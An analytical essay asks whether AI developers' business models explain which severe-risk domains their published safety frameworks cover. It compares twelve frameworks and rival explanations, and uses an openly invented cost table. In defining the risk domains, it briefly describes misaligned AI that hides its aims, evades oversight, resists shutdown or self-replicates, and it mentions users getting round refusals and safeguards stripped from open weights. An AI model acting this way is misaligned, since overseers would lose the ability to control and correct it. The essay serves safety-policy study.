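# Do business models explain which risks AI developers cover in their safety frameworks?

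## Which risks do AI developers cover, and how do their lists differ?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks it will test its models for and says what it will do if a model reaches a set limit. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. Each company names its own risk domains, which are areas of severe harm such as cyberattack or biological weapons. A company's coverage is the set of domains it names, and it varies a good deal between companies.

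Cohere and Amazon both sell AI to other businesses, yet their lists barely overlap. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises résumés for a hiring manager, and rates a discriminatory result as high in both likelihood and severity. It rates insecure code written for a customer's own programmers as medium to high on both. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets limits for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. The two lists come closest on cyberattacks, because Cohere also rates malware.

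Business models, meaning how companies earn money from AI and how their models reach users, may explain such differences. A company that publishes its models for anyone to download faces different dangers and commercial incentives from one that runs a chatbot. Developers mostly give other reasons, chiefly how capable their models are and how plausible each threat is. Law and imitation of other developers could also shape the lists. The simplest version of the business explanation is hard to apply to Cohere and Amazon, because their lists differ even though the label "sells to businesses" fits both.

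### How companies came to publish frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A promise to governments made the practice common. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced as a world first in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Signatories without a framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

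*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, is fairly specific about procedure. Signatories were to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. The text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks" but lists no risk domains. Signatories were also to consider a model's capabilities together with the context in which they develop and deploy it. A company could cite that clause to justify fitting its list of risks to its customers, so the commitments allowed some tailoring to the business from the start.

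Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. The nonprofit METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve that published a framework and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework.

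The developers with no framework to compare include Mistral, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Technology Innovation Institute. All five have relied heavily on open-weight release, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Such a release cannot be undone. Their absence leaves few frameworks for testing whether open-weight release shapes coverage, and the missing ones would help most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded review of nine companies, still found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) in July 2026.

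### What the risk domains mean

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks cover CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority add risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Companies that cover the same risk sometimes set different limits for it. The limits quoted below come from METR's December 2025 excerpts of the frameworks.

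**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.** The concern is uplift, which is how much a model helps a person cause harm beyond what other tools already allow. Amazon sets its limit at a model whose interactive instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. Several companies cover only some of these weapons. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, lists only biological threats, and Meta lists chemical and biological threats.

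**Cyberattack.** Companies that list "cyber" as a risk may mean different harms by it. Developers look for models that can find and exploit software flaws, or carry out a whole attack with little human help. Magic, a start-up that builds models for programming, would act if a model cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of ten or more. Meta also counts automated fraud, such as long romance-and-investment scams run entirely by AI.

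**Automated AI research** means AI doing the work of AI researchers. It is dangerous mostly because faster research could produce other dangerous capabilities before anyone has built safeguards against them. Anthropic's lower limit was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. OpenAI's highest limit includes a model that produces a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

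**Autonomous replication, misalignment and loss of control.** A model capable of autonomous replication could copy itself to new servers, keep itself running and fund its own operation. In Magic's version, the model funds its copies through cybercrime. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and may hide that it is doing so. Google DeepMind tries to catch this early by measuring whether a model understands its own situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. Loss of control is the broadest term, covering any way in which people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down an AI system, so it includes much of what the other terms cover. Companies draw the boundaries between these risks differently, and "autonomy domains" is a convenient name for all of them together with automated AI research.

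**Harmful manipulation.** A person, company or state could use a model's persuasive ability to do harm on a large scale, for instance by interfering in an election. Some developers call this risk "persuasion" in their frameworks.

Discrimination and insecure code fit poorly with the other risks on these lists. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as especially valuable for risks where the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. A biased hiring tool does real damage but is hard to fit into that description. Cohere included this kind of risk anyway, and NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside CBRN weapons.

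### Twelve lists in December 2025

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) is the fullest side-by-side record of the risks developers cover. The middle column of the table below follows METR's entries, slightly shortened. The right-hand column, which is not from METR, describes how each company earned money from AI and released its main models at about the time it wrote its framework. "Closed release" means that the developer offers a model only through its own product or interface, where it can monitor and stop use. An API is an interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model.

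| Developer | Risk domains in the framework | Business model when it wrote the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Sold API access and subscriptions to its Claude assistant; closed release |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Sold ChatGPT subscriptions and API access; closed release |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Google built Gemini into its consumer products and sold it by subscription and through its cloud; closed release, with smaller open-weight models |
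| Magic | Cyberattack; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Investor-funded start-up developing coding models; no open-weight release |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Korean search company that used its models in its own services and sold them to businesses; closed release |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Earned its money from advertising and gave its assistant away; open-weight release of Llama |
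| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity | Sold cloud computing and AI services to governments and companies; open-weight release of its Arabic-English Jais models |
| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) | Sold models to enterprises by API, through cloud providers and as private installations; published some weights for non-commercial use |
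| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Sold cloud access to models, notably OpenAI's, and Copilot subscriptions; open-weight release of its own small Phi models |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | Sold its Nova models and other developers' models through its cloud; closed release of Nova |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Sold access to its Grok chatbot through subscriptions, and an API; closed release of current models, with an older one's weights published |
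| NVIDIA | Cyberattack; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | Sold chips and computing systems; open-weight release of its own models |

Two careful people could count the risks in either column and get different totals. METR counted cyber operations for Anthropic, although in the version METR read, Anthropic set no limit for cyberattack and promised only to investigate the capability and perhaps set a limit later. OpenAI kept a second list of "research categories", which it watched but did not yet treat as full domains. That list held autonomous replication, undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. METR left those out of OpenAI's entry, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for breaking autonomy into such parts. Meta did not make automated AI research a domain, but considered it when testing for cyber and chemical or biological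 risk because it could strengthen a model's other abilities. NVIDIA called its four domains "potential" risks and let the categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

The companies' businesses can be described just as loosely. Google runs consumer products, sells to enterprises and publishes some model weights. Microsoft sells models that another company trained. Someone who already knows which risks a company covers can usually find a feature of its business to match, which is a reason to distrust any explanation that looks convincing for only one company.

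The table shows the developers' lists at one date, and the lists change. Within nine months, two of the leading developers moved in opposite directions on the same risk. In METR's March 2025 edition of the same survey, OpenAI's entry included persuasion, all of CBRN and model autonomy, while Google DeepMind's had no manipulation domain. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation by the December edition.

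Several lists have changed again since December. METR's index shows that Anthropic replaced the version in the table with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. Meta and xAI have also revised their frameworks. OpenAI published an additional document, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it names cyberattack, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If that summary is right, OpenAI again lists persuasion, now under the name harmful manipulation, and its coverage depends on which document is assessed. The same problem arose in December 2025, when Anthropic published a separate compliance framework alongside its main policy. Stelling and colleagues scored only the main policy, which they considered more comprehensive.

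### A risk can be named, tested, or handled under another policy

A gap in the table shows only that a company's framework leaves out that risk. The company can still test for the risk or address it under another policy. A company can also name a risk in its framework but do little testing for it.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer testing for risks without making a framework decision about them. It tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 35 hacking challenges, 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known software vulnerabilities, and an exercise in exploiting the Firefox browser, while the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic also tested whether the model could run influence operations, using scenarios about voter suppression and stirring up domestic polarisation. For both hacking and influence operations, the Future of Life Institute recorded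 the decision under Anthropic's safety framework as not applicable, so the framework's decisions alone don't show that this testing took place.

Companies that name the same risk can test for it in very different depth. OpenAI and xAI both name cyberattack, for example. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported results on 15 simulated networks and on attempts to break widely used, well-defended software, and it brought in a private testing firm and two government institutes. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported two public benchmarks and a comparison with other models. xAI's framework also names loss of control, but the tests it reported in that area measured dishonesty and flattery, and none covered automated AI research. These comparisons rely on what companies chose to publish, so they may understate the testing done by a company that publishes little. They may also overstate what a company does, because it may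 not follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

OpenAI, for example, removed persuasion from its safety framework but said it would handle the risk elsewhere, through its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), said OpenAI may have moved the topic into its existing guidelines and usage restrictions. That is a fair reading, so the removal does not show that OpenAI stopped caring about persuasion. But usage rules only restrict what customers do, and OpenAI could enforce them without measuring how persuasive a new model is before release. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists manipulation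 tests for GPT-5.5 as "Not Mentioned", while Google DeepMind, which kept manipulation in its framework, reported a study with human participants and a score against an alert threshold.

Amazon looks for unfair outputs, but outside its safety framework, which bears on the contrast with Cohere. The framework contains no limit for discrimination, and Amazon describes it there as a complement to a broader responsible-AI programme with eight dimensions. In a separate disclosure, Amazon reports that it attacks its own models to find failures of privacy, fairness and veracity as well as security. No rule requires a bad result in these tests to stop a launch, whereas crossing the framework's limit for CBRN weapons would stop one until Amazon had added adequate safeguards.

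A company that names a risk domain and sets a limit for it commits, at least on paper, to hold back a model that exceeds the limit. Under SB 53, the California law that has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Coverage is therefore good evidence of what a developer is willing to be held to in public, but weak evidence of what its staff worry about. Companies seldom explain their omissions. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored, all but Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got 10% or less for giving reasons to exclude a risk. Cohere had the lowest overall score, but it did address the dangers missing from its list. It wrote that research on autonomy, self-replication and weapons was still too immature to rely on, and that it would concentrate on risks it could measure or observe today.

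## How could a business model shape the risks a company covers?

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one publishes its model's weights and the other sells access through an API. A criminal could misuse either model, but only the API seller can notice the misuse and close the account. The companies also have different customers and would lose different amounts of money by holding a model back. There are six ways differences like these could affect which risks a company names: through exposure, control, customer demand, liability and reputation, the cost of testing, and the cost of a limit that blocks a profitable release.

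### How the release route changes the danger

Exposure means the harms that a way of distributing a model makes possible. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues propose rules for open-weight developers on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer. They point out that a published model is available to everyone at once, from ordinary users who copy a known trick for getting round its refusals to well-funded teams that can retrain it. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards and republish the model, so ordinary users only have to download it.

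Releasing model weights openly increases some risks more than others. Tse and colleagues expect it to make large-scale manipulation easier, because anyone running the model can remove the marks that identify its output as AI-generated. They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Exposure therefore gives an open-weight developer good reason to cover misuse but little reason to cover the autonomy domains. A company's business model also affects who is exposed. A chatbot company serves the public directly, whereas a company that sells a hiring tool puts job applicants at risk of discrimination.

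Control means the safeguards a company still has after release. An API seller can monitor use, check who its customers are, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. An open-weight developer gives up all of these and, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, can't make sure that every copy receives a safety update. Tse and colleagues conclude that limits for open-weight models may need to be set at a lower level of capability. Open-weight models would then reach their limits sooner.

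A developer can argue that its release adds little danger if similar models or tools already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls the added danger marginal risk and sets out six steps for assessing it (summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, 2024). An analyst describes the threat, assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gathers evidence of how much risk publishing the weights adds, judges how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was insufficient to do this well for threats such as cyberattack and biological weapons. An open-weight developer whose models trail the best ones may be right to leave a domain out because its releases add little risk. Leaving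 it out also suits the developer commercially, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason was decisive.

### Who would pay for the harm

An AI developer's business customers will pay to avoid losses of their own. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Bad advice would hurt an agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for the mistakes. However, the developer doesn't capture the full value of that investment and may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit.

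Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic ones. Customers also have less reason to pay for protection against catastrophes, because most victims of a biological attack would never have bought the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the problem with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault. The fault could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car, and companies tend to invest too little in protecting people who aren't their customers. Customer demand should therefore push a company that sells to businesses to cover discrimination and insecure code, but do much less to make it cover CBRN weapons.

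A company can lose money when it harms outsiders, through legal liability or damage to its reputation. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias does. Ten interviews about matters such as bias and privacy can't establish how companies treat weapons risks, but they are direct testimony that commercial pressure affects what companies test.

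Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from naming a risk, because a bad test result may become evidence against the company. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows in a theoretical model that firms learn more about their products' dangers when the law lets them withhold unfavorable findings. By the same logic, a developer that must publish its tests for every domain it names may prefer to name fewer domains and investigate the rest privately.

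### What it costs to name a risk

The cost of testing varies widely, even within a single domain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether models help people make weapons. In one Amazon evaluation of biological risk, three experts scored answers to 120 prompts. The paper's own study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and used 67 experts and 527 red teams (groups that try to get dangerous help from a model). A company can therefore add biological weapons to its list of risks fairly cheaply. Testing an open-weight model properly costs more, because the developer also has to find out what the model can do after someone retrains it to remove the safeguards.

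A blocked release can cost a company far more than the tests. Askell and colleagues count as costs both the lost advantage of being first to market and the lost revenue from products a company decides not to build. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, the cloud analyst David Linthicum argued in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a government order would cost it billions in revenue. This is one analyst's opinion about a government order, but a company's own limit could delay the same revenue.

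An API seller whose model reaches a limit can often keep some of the income by serving only vetted customers or blocking certain topics. An open-weight developer has fewer options, though it can still delay release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3. It then widened access and offered an API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations.

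### A simple decision rule

Taken together, the six routes suggest that a company names a risk domain when:

*expected private benefit > cost of testing + (chance of reaching the limit × loss from a delayed or restricted release)*

The benefit includes reassured customers, fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. Only what the public commitment adds counts, because a company can test for a risk without naming it. The rule assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues say they don't find this assumption plausible, but they often make it to show how companies would behave in a bad case.

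The figures below are invented. They describe two developers with equally capable models, each deciding whether to name cyberattack.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | API seller | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from reassured customers | 7 | 2 |
| Benefit from fewer lawsuits and a better reputation | 5 | 13 |
| **Total benefit** | **12** | **15** |
| Cost of testing | 3 | 5 |
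| Chance that the next model reaches the limit | 10% | 20% |
| Loss if it does | 40 | 150 |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | 4 | 30 |
| **Total cost** | **7** | **35** |
| Decision | Names cyberattack | Leaves it out |

The open-weight developer gains more by naming cyberattack, because misuse of its model is more likely and harder to stop. It still leaves the domain out because its limit has to be lower. Its next model is therefore twice as likely to reach that limit, and reaching it means giving up the release its business depends on. The developer would name cyberattack if a blocked release cost less than $50 million. At $50 million, a 20% chance of the loss comes to $10 million, which with $5 million of testing equals the benefit. A blocked release might cost less than that for a company that could earn most of its money from an API version instead.

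The calculation also assumes that the company would keep its promise. If the open-weight developer expected to hold back only one in four models that reached the limit, its expected loss would fall from $30 million to $7.5 million. Its total cost would then be $12.5 million, and it would name cyberattack as a covered risk unless it expected to lose a lot by breaking its promise. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is small compared with these sums.

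*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from promises they had made to the US government. One promise was to protect model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they did so, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They may still have kept the promise, but if a company can sign a commitment without letting outsiders check it, publishing a long list of risks places little burden on it.

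### No study has tested the explanation directly

No published study appears to test whether business models explain which risk domains companies name. The closest is by Wan and colleagues, who scored 13 developers on 100 transparency indicators and sorted them by business model, using a rule that anyone can check. A developer with both a consumer app on the Google Play Store and its own API counted as hybrid, one with only the API as business-facing, and one with only the app as consumer-facing. Amazon was classified as business-facing, Meta as consumer-facing and xAI as hybrid.

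On average, the four business-facing developers scored more than twice as high on transparency as the hybrid ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on the model's risks when they build on it. But the group is small and its scores vary widely. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored between 66 and 95, while Amazon scored 39, below the average for all 13 developers. A high score also doesn't show that a company covers many risks, since it can be very open about a short list.

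*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence from 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. It argues that commercial incentives steer companies away from studying risks in deployed products. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medicine and finance. But the figure for universities was 6%, and they have no commercial chatbots to protect. Most of the neglect must therefore have some other cause, perhaps that outsiders can't get data on how people use these products.

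Wan and colleagues also report that one of the companies that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. So selling to businesses could equally explain why a company discloses a lot or why it refuses to disclose.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

The decision rule is flexible in the same way. Someone defending the business explanation could say that an open-weight developer names cyberattack because of its exposure, or leaves it out because of what it would lose from a blocked release. Outsiders can't see the benefit or the loss, so the defender could choose figures to suit either result. The explanation would then fit every possible list of risks, so it wouldn't show why a developer chose a particular one.

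A fairer test relies on two things outsiders can see: how a company releases its models and who its customers are. Sometimes a company's exposure to a risk gives it a reason to name that domain, while what it would lose from a blocked release gives it a reason not to. In those cases, the business explanation should predict that the company names the domain, and an omission should count against the explanation. The effect of a possible blocked release then needs separate evidence, which could come from timing. A company worried about a blocked release would name a domain while its models were far below the limit, then loosen or drop the limit as they approached it.

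The business-model explanation also needs a fixed prediction for the autonomy domains, which cover automated AI research and misaligned models. Much of the danger in these domains arises inside the developer, before any customer is involved, and the people harmed would mostly be outsiders. Business models therefore give companies little reason to name these domains, and it counts against the explanation when a company does.

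| Company type | Domains the business explanation predicts | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer, such as Meta | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, because it can't monitor or recall copies | It leaves out any of these, or names an autonomy domain |
| Seller to businesses, such as Cohere or Amazon | Discrimination, insecure code and cyberattack, because these hurt its customers | It names only catastrophic harms, with nothing on errors that hurt customers |
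| Consumer chatbot company, such as xAI | Harmful manipulation and child sexual exploitation, because it deals with the public directly and would take the blame | It leaves these out, or names loss of control |
| Seller of chips and platforms, such as NVIDIA | Misuse domains and discrimination, because businesses build on its models and holding one back costs little beside chip sales | Its list is shorter than those of companies that live by selling models, or includes an autonomy domain |
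| Closed developer with both consumers and businesses as customers, such as OpenAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, because it can restrict a model without withdrawing it | It leaves out manipulation, or names automated AI research |

These predictions follow from the routes, but they were made after the companies' lists were public, so a match with a list from 2025 is weaker evidence than a match with a later change. Several types also have only one or two companies, so a single match could easily be luck.

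### What the rival explanations predict

If the capability of a company's models determines which risks it covers, companies with equally strong models should have similar lists whatever they sell, and a company's list should grow as its models improve. The effect of capability is hard to separate from that of open-weight release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds that closed models outperform open-weight ones in every generation it compares. In its economic model, a developer that starts with a weaker AI model also has more reason to choose partial openness. An open-weight developer might therefore have a short list simply because its models are less capable.

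The plausibility of each threat should affect all developers alike, since most of the evidence is public. For example, a convincing trial showing that models help novices make a weapon should lead several companies to cover that risk at about the same time.

A law should make companies' lists of risks converge on the categories it names, soon after it takes effect and only among the companies it covers. The threat of a law can affect companies earlier. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which even modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict environmental laws among voters, activists and officials, most of all when a whole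 industry joined. AI companies of every type could want to reduce support for strict laws, which helps explain why they publish frameworks at all, but not why Cohere's list differs from Amazon's.

If companies imitate each other, the text of their frameworks should show it. For example, a later framework might borrow an earlier company's domains and wording even where they suit neither the borrower's models nor its customers. Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence of copying. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same result on 85 of their 100 indicators, but the two companies' similar businesses could also explain this. Imitation can also lead companies to cover fewer risks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow.

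If founders' beliefs determine which risks a company covers, its list should match what the founders feared before they had a product, and it should stay the same if the business model changes. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that concern about large-scale AI risks helped motivate the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. But they left values out of their analysis of company incentives because it was unclear how those values would translate into particular research priorities. Safety frameworks raise a similar difficulty. A founder's fear of losing control of AI predicts the autonomy domains quite well, but it is little help in predicting whether a framework will cover persuasion.

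Useful evidence would come from a company that changes its business model while its models improve at an ordinary pace. If business models explain which risks a company covers, a chatbot company that starts selling mainly to businesses should add harms to those customers when it next revises its framework. If capability explains coverage, the framework shouldn't change until the company has a stronger model, and if founders' beliefs explain it, the framework shouldn't change at all. But companies don't change business models at random. An open-weight developer may stop publishing weights because its newest model is more dangerous, so capability and business model would change together. Better evidence would come from a company that releases two equally capable models in different ways and sets different limits for them.

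If a company changes its list of risks while its business stays the same, that can also count against the business explanation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion, though neither had obviously changed how it sold its models.

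## What reasons do developers give for their choices?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion in 2025, and neither mentioned customers or revenue when explaining its choice. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, while Google DeepMind cited its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Reasons like these are the main alternative to the business explanation. They can be tested the same way, by working out which risks each reason would lead developers to list and comparing those with the risks they actually list.

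### The published criteria

Meta (2025) set out four criteria in the framework it published that February, and aimed to cover only risks that met all of them. OpenAI set out five in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that April, and acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed them. OpenAI uses its criteria to choose "tracked categories", the capabilities it measures whenever it deploys a model that its framework covers.

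| Criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and at least one scenario along it that it can simulate | "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
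| Catastrophic (Meta) or severe (OpenAI) | The outcome would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | A plausible account of the threat ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or with economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Existing tools and resources can't produce the outcome at that scale, for that actor or at that cost | The same, but the comparison is with tools other than frontier AI, such as those available in 2021 |
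| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the catastrophic effects at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent them once the outcome occurs | Severe harms are "immediately felt", or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" |

Meta's 2025 version of "net new" compared a model with all existing tools, which could include a rival's chatbot. A developer slightly behind the leaders could argue that its model added nothing new. In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changed the comparison to existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so a company can no longer dismiss a risk because another company's model already poses it.

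The industry's shared rationale, published by the Frontier Model Forum, is similar. The Forum adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. Unlike Meta and OpenAI, it also argues that governments in different countries generally recognise these extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other harms from AI. The Forum found an emerging consensus on covering CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour, and all its members covered at least two of the three. But those members are the developers themselves, so the rationale mostly describes what they had already chosen and can't serve as an independent check on that choice.

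Google DeepMind explains much less. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattack and machine-learning research because "early research" suggested that severe harm was most likely there. By November 2025 the company had added harmful manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the same reason for the longer list, which doesn't explain why the list changed. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google described no formal method for identifying its domains, and found none at xAI either.

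Google gave a more specific reason for removing autonomy, a domain its first framework had included (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025 it stopped treating autonomy as a form of misuse because its threat models (step-by-step accounts of how a model could lead to harm) suggested that no extra safeguards on deployment would be necessary. It moved most of the risk to a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning more easily than a reference to "early research".

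Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it had drawn on commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. In a footnote, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. That doesn't fully explain the omission, because Anthropic promised to investigate cyberattacks without yet setting a limit and could have done the same for persuasion.

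### Harmful manipulation under Meta's four criteria

Suppose a small group uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters before a close national election, and persuades enough of them to stay home to change the result. Meta's framework has no domain for this risk. Someone applying the four criteria could defend either leaving it out or including it.

The causal pathway is easy to describe. The model talks to voters, some change their plans, turnout falls and a different candidate wins. Meta also wants a scenario it can simulate, but accepts one that covers only an essential part of the pathway. Researchers can simulate the conversations. In Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind said it had developed new manipulation tests that include human participants. Nobody can simulate a whole election, but the same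 is true of a pandemic, so the case probably counts as plausible.

Whether election manipulation counts as catastrophic depends on how many of its later effects are included. A manipulated election kills nobody directly. If the winner then starts a war, the deaths could reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands, though each added step makes the account more speculative. The answer also depends on whose financial threshold is used. A manipulated election that cost the economy $50 billion would meet the Frontier Model Forum's threshold of tens of billions of dollars but fall well short of OpenAI's.

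Whether the outcome is "net new" depends on who runs the campaign. Governments have run propaganda operations for generations, so a model might only make theirs cheaper. A small group could never have hired enough people to hold millions of individual conversations, so for that group the outcome is new. Meta's wording allows for this because it mentions the actor and the cost.

The criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" leaves the most room for judgement, because whether a campaign to manipulate an election meets it depends on which outcome is considered. The election result could qualify, since people feel its effects once the winner takes office and a court may have no practical way to undo it. If the outcome is instead the spread of false beliefs, journalists and officials have weeks to notice and respond. Manipulation then stays off the list, because Meta says it handles harms that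 unfold gradually, or that people can partly remedy, through other safety processes.

Developers don't apply this criterion very strictly to the risks they do cover. An engineered pandemic would spread over weeks or months, and vaccines and treatment could prevent some deaths. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable", but it did not say which criterion persuasion had failed. Meta counts mass scams as a cyber risk, although those losses build up one victim at a time and banks can sometimes recover the money. When Meta later added loss of control under nearly the same criteria, it assumed that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize". One could make the same assumption about a country where AI manipulates most political debate.

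Google DeepMind covers manipulation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), even though it accepts many of the facts that might keep the risk off Meta's list. The framework calls the research on manipulation "nascent" and Google's own limit "exploratory". Google also expects the harm to arrive more slowly than in other domains and thinks society could defend itself, but it uses these two points to argue against very costly security for the model's weights, not to leave the risk out. So two companies can agree about how fast and how reversible a harm is and still disagree about whether to cover it. They disagree about what a safety framework is for, and better evidence about manipulation wouldn't settle that.

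### Do the most capable developers cover the most risks?

The developers with the strongest models didn't always name the most risk domains in METR's December 2025 survey. Google DeepMind had a leading model and the longest list, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which also had leading models, each named only three domains. Magic, a coding start-up without a leading model, named four, including automated AI research and autonomous replication. Naver, a Korean search company that also lacked a leading model, named loss of control. Meta named none of the autonomy domains in 2025, though its models were much more widely used than Magic's or Naver's. Domain counts are a rough measure, but the contrast between Meta and these two companies doesn't depend on them.

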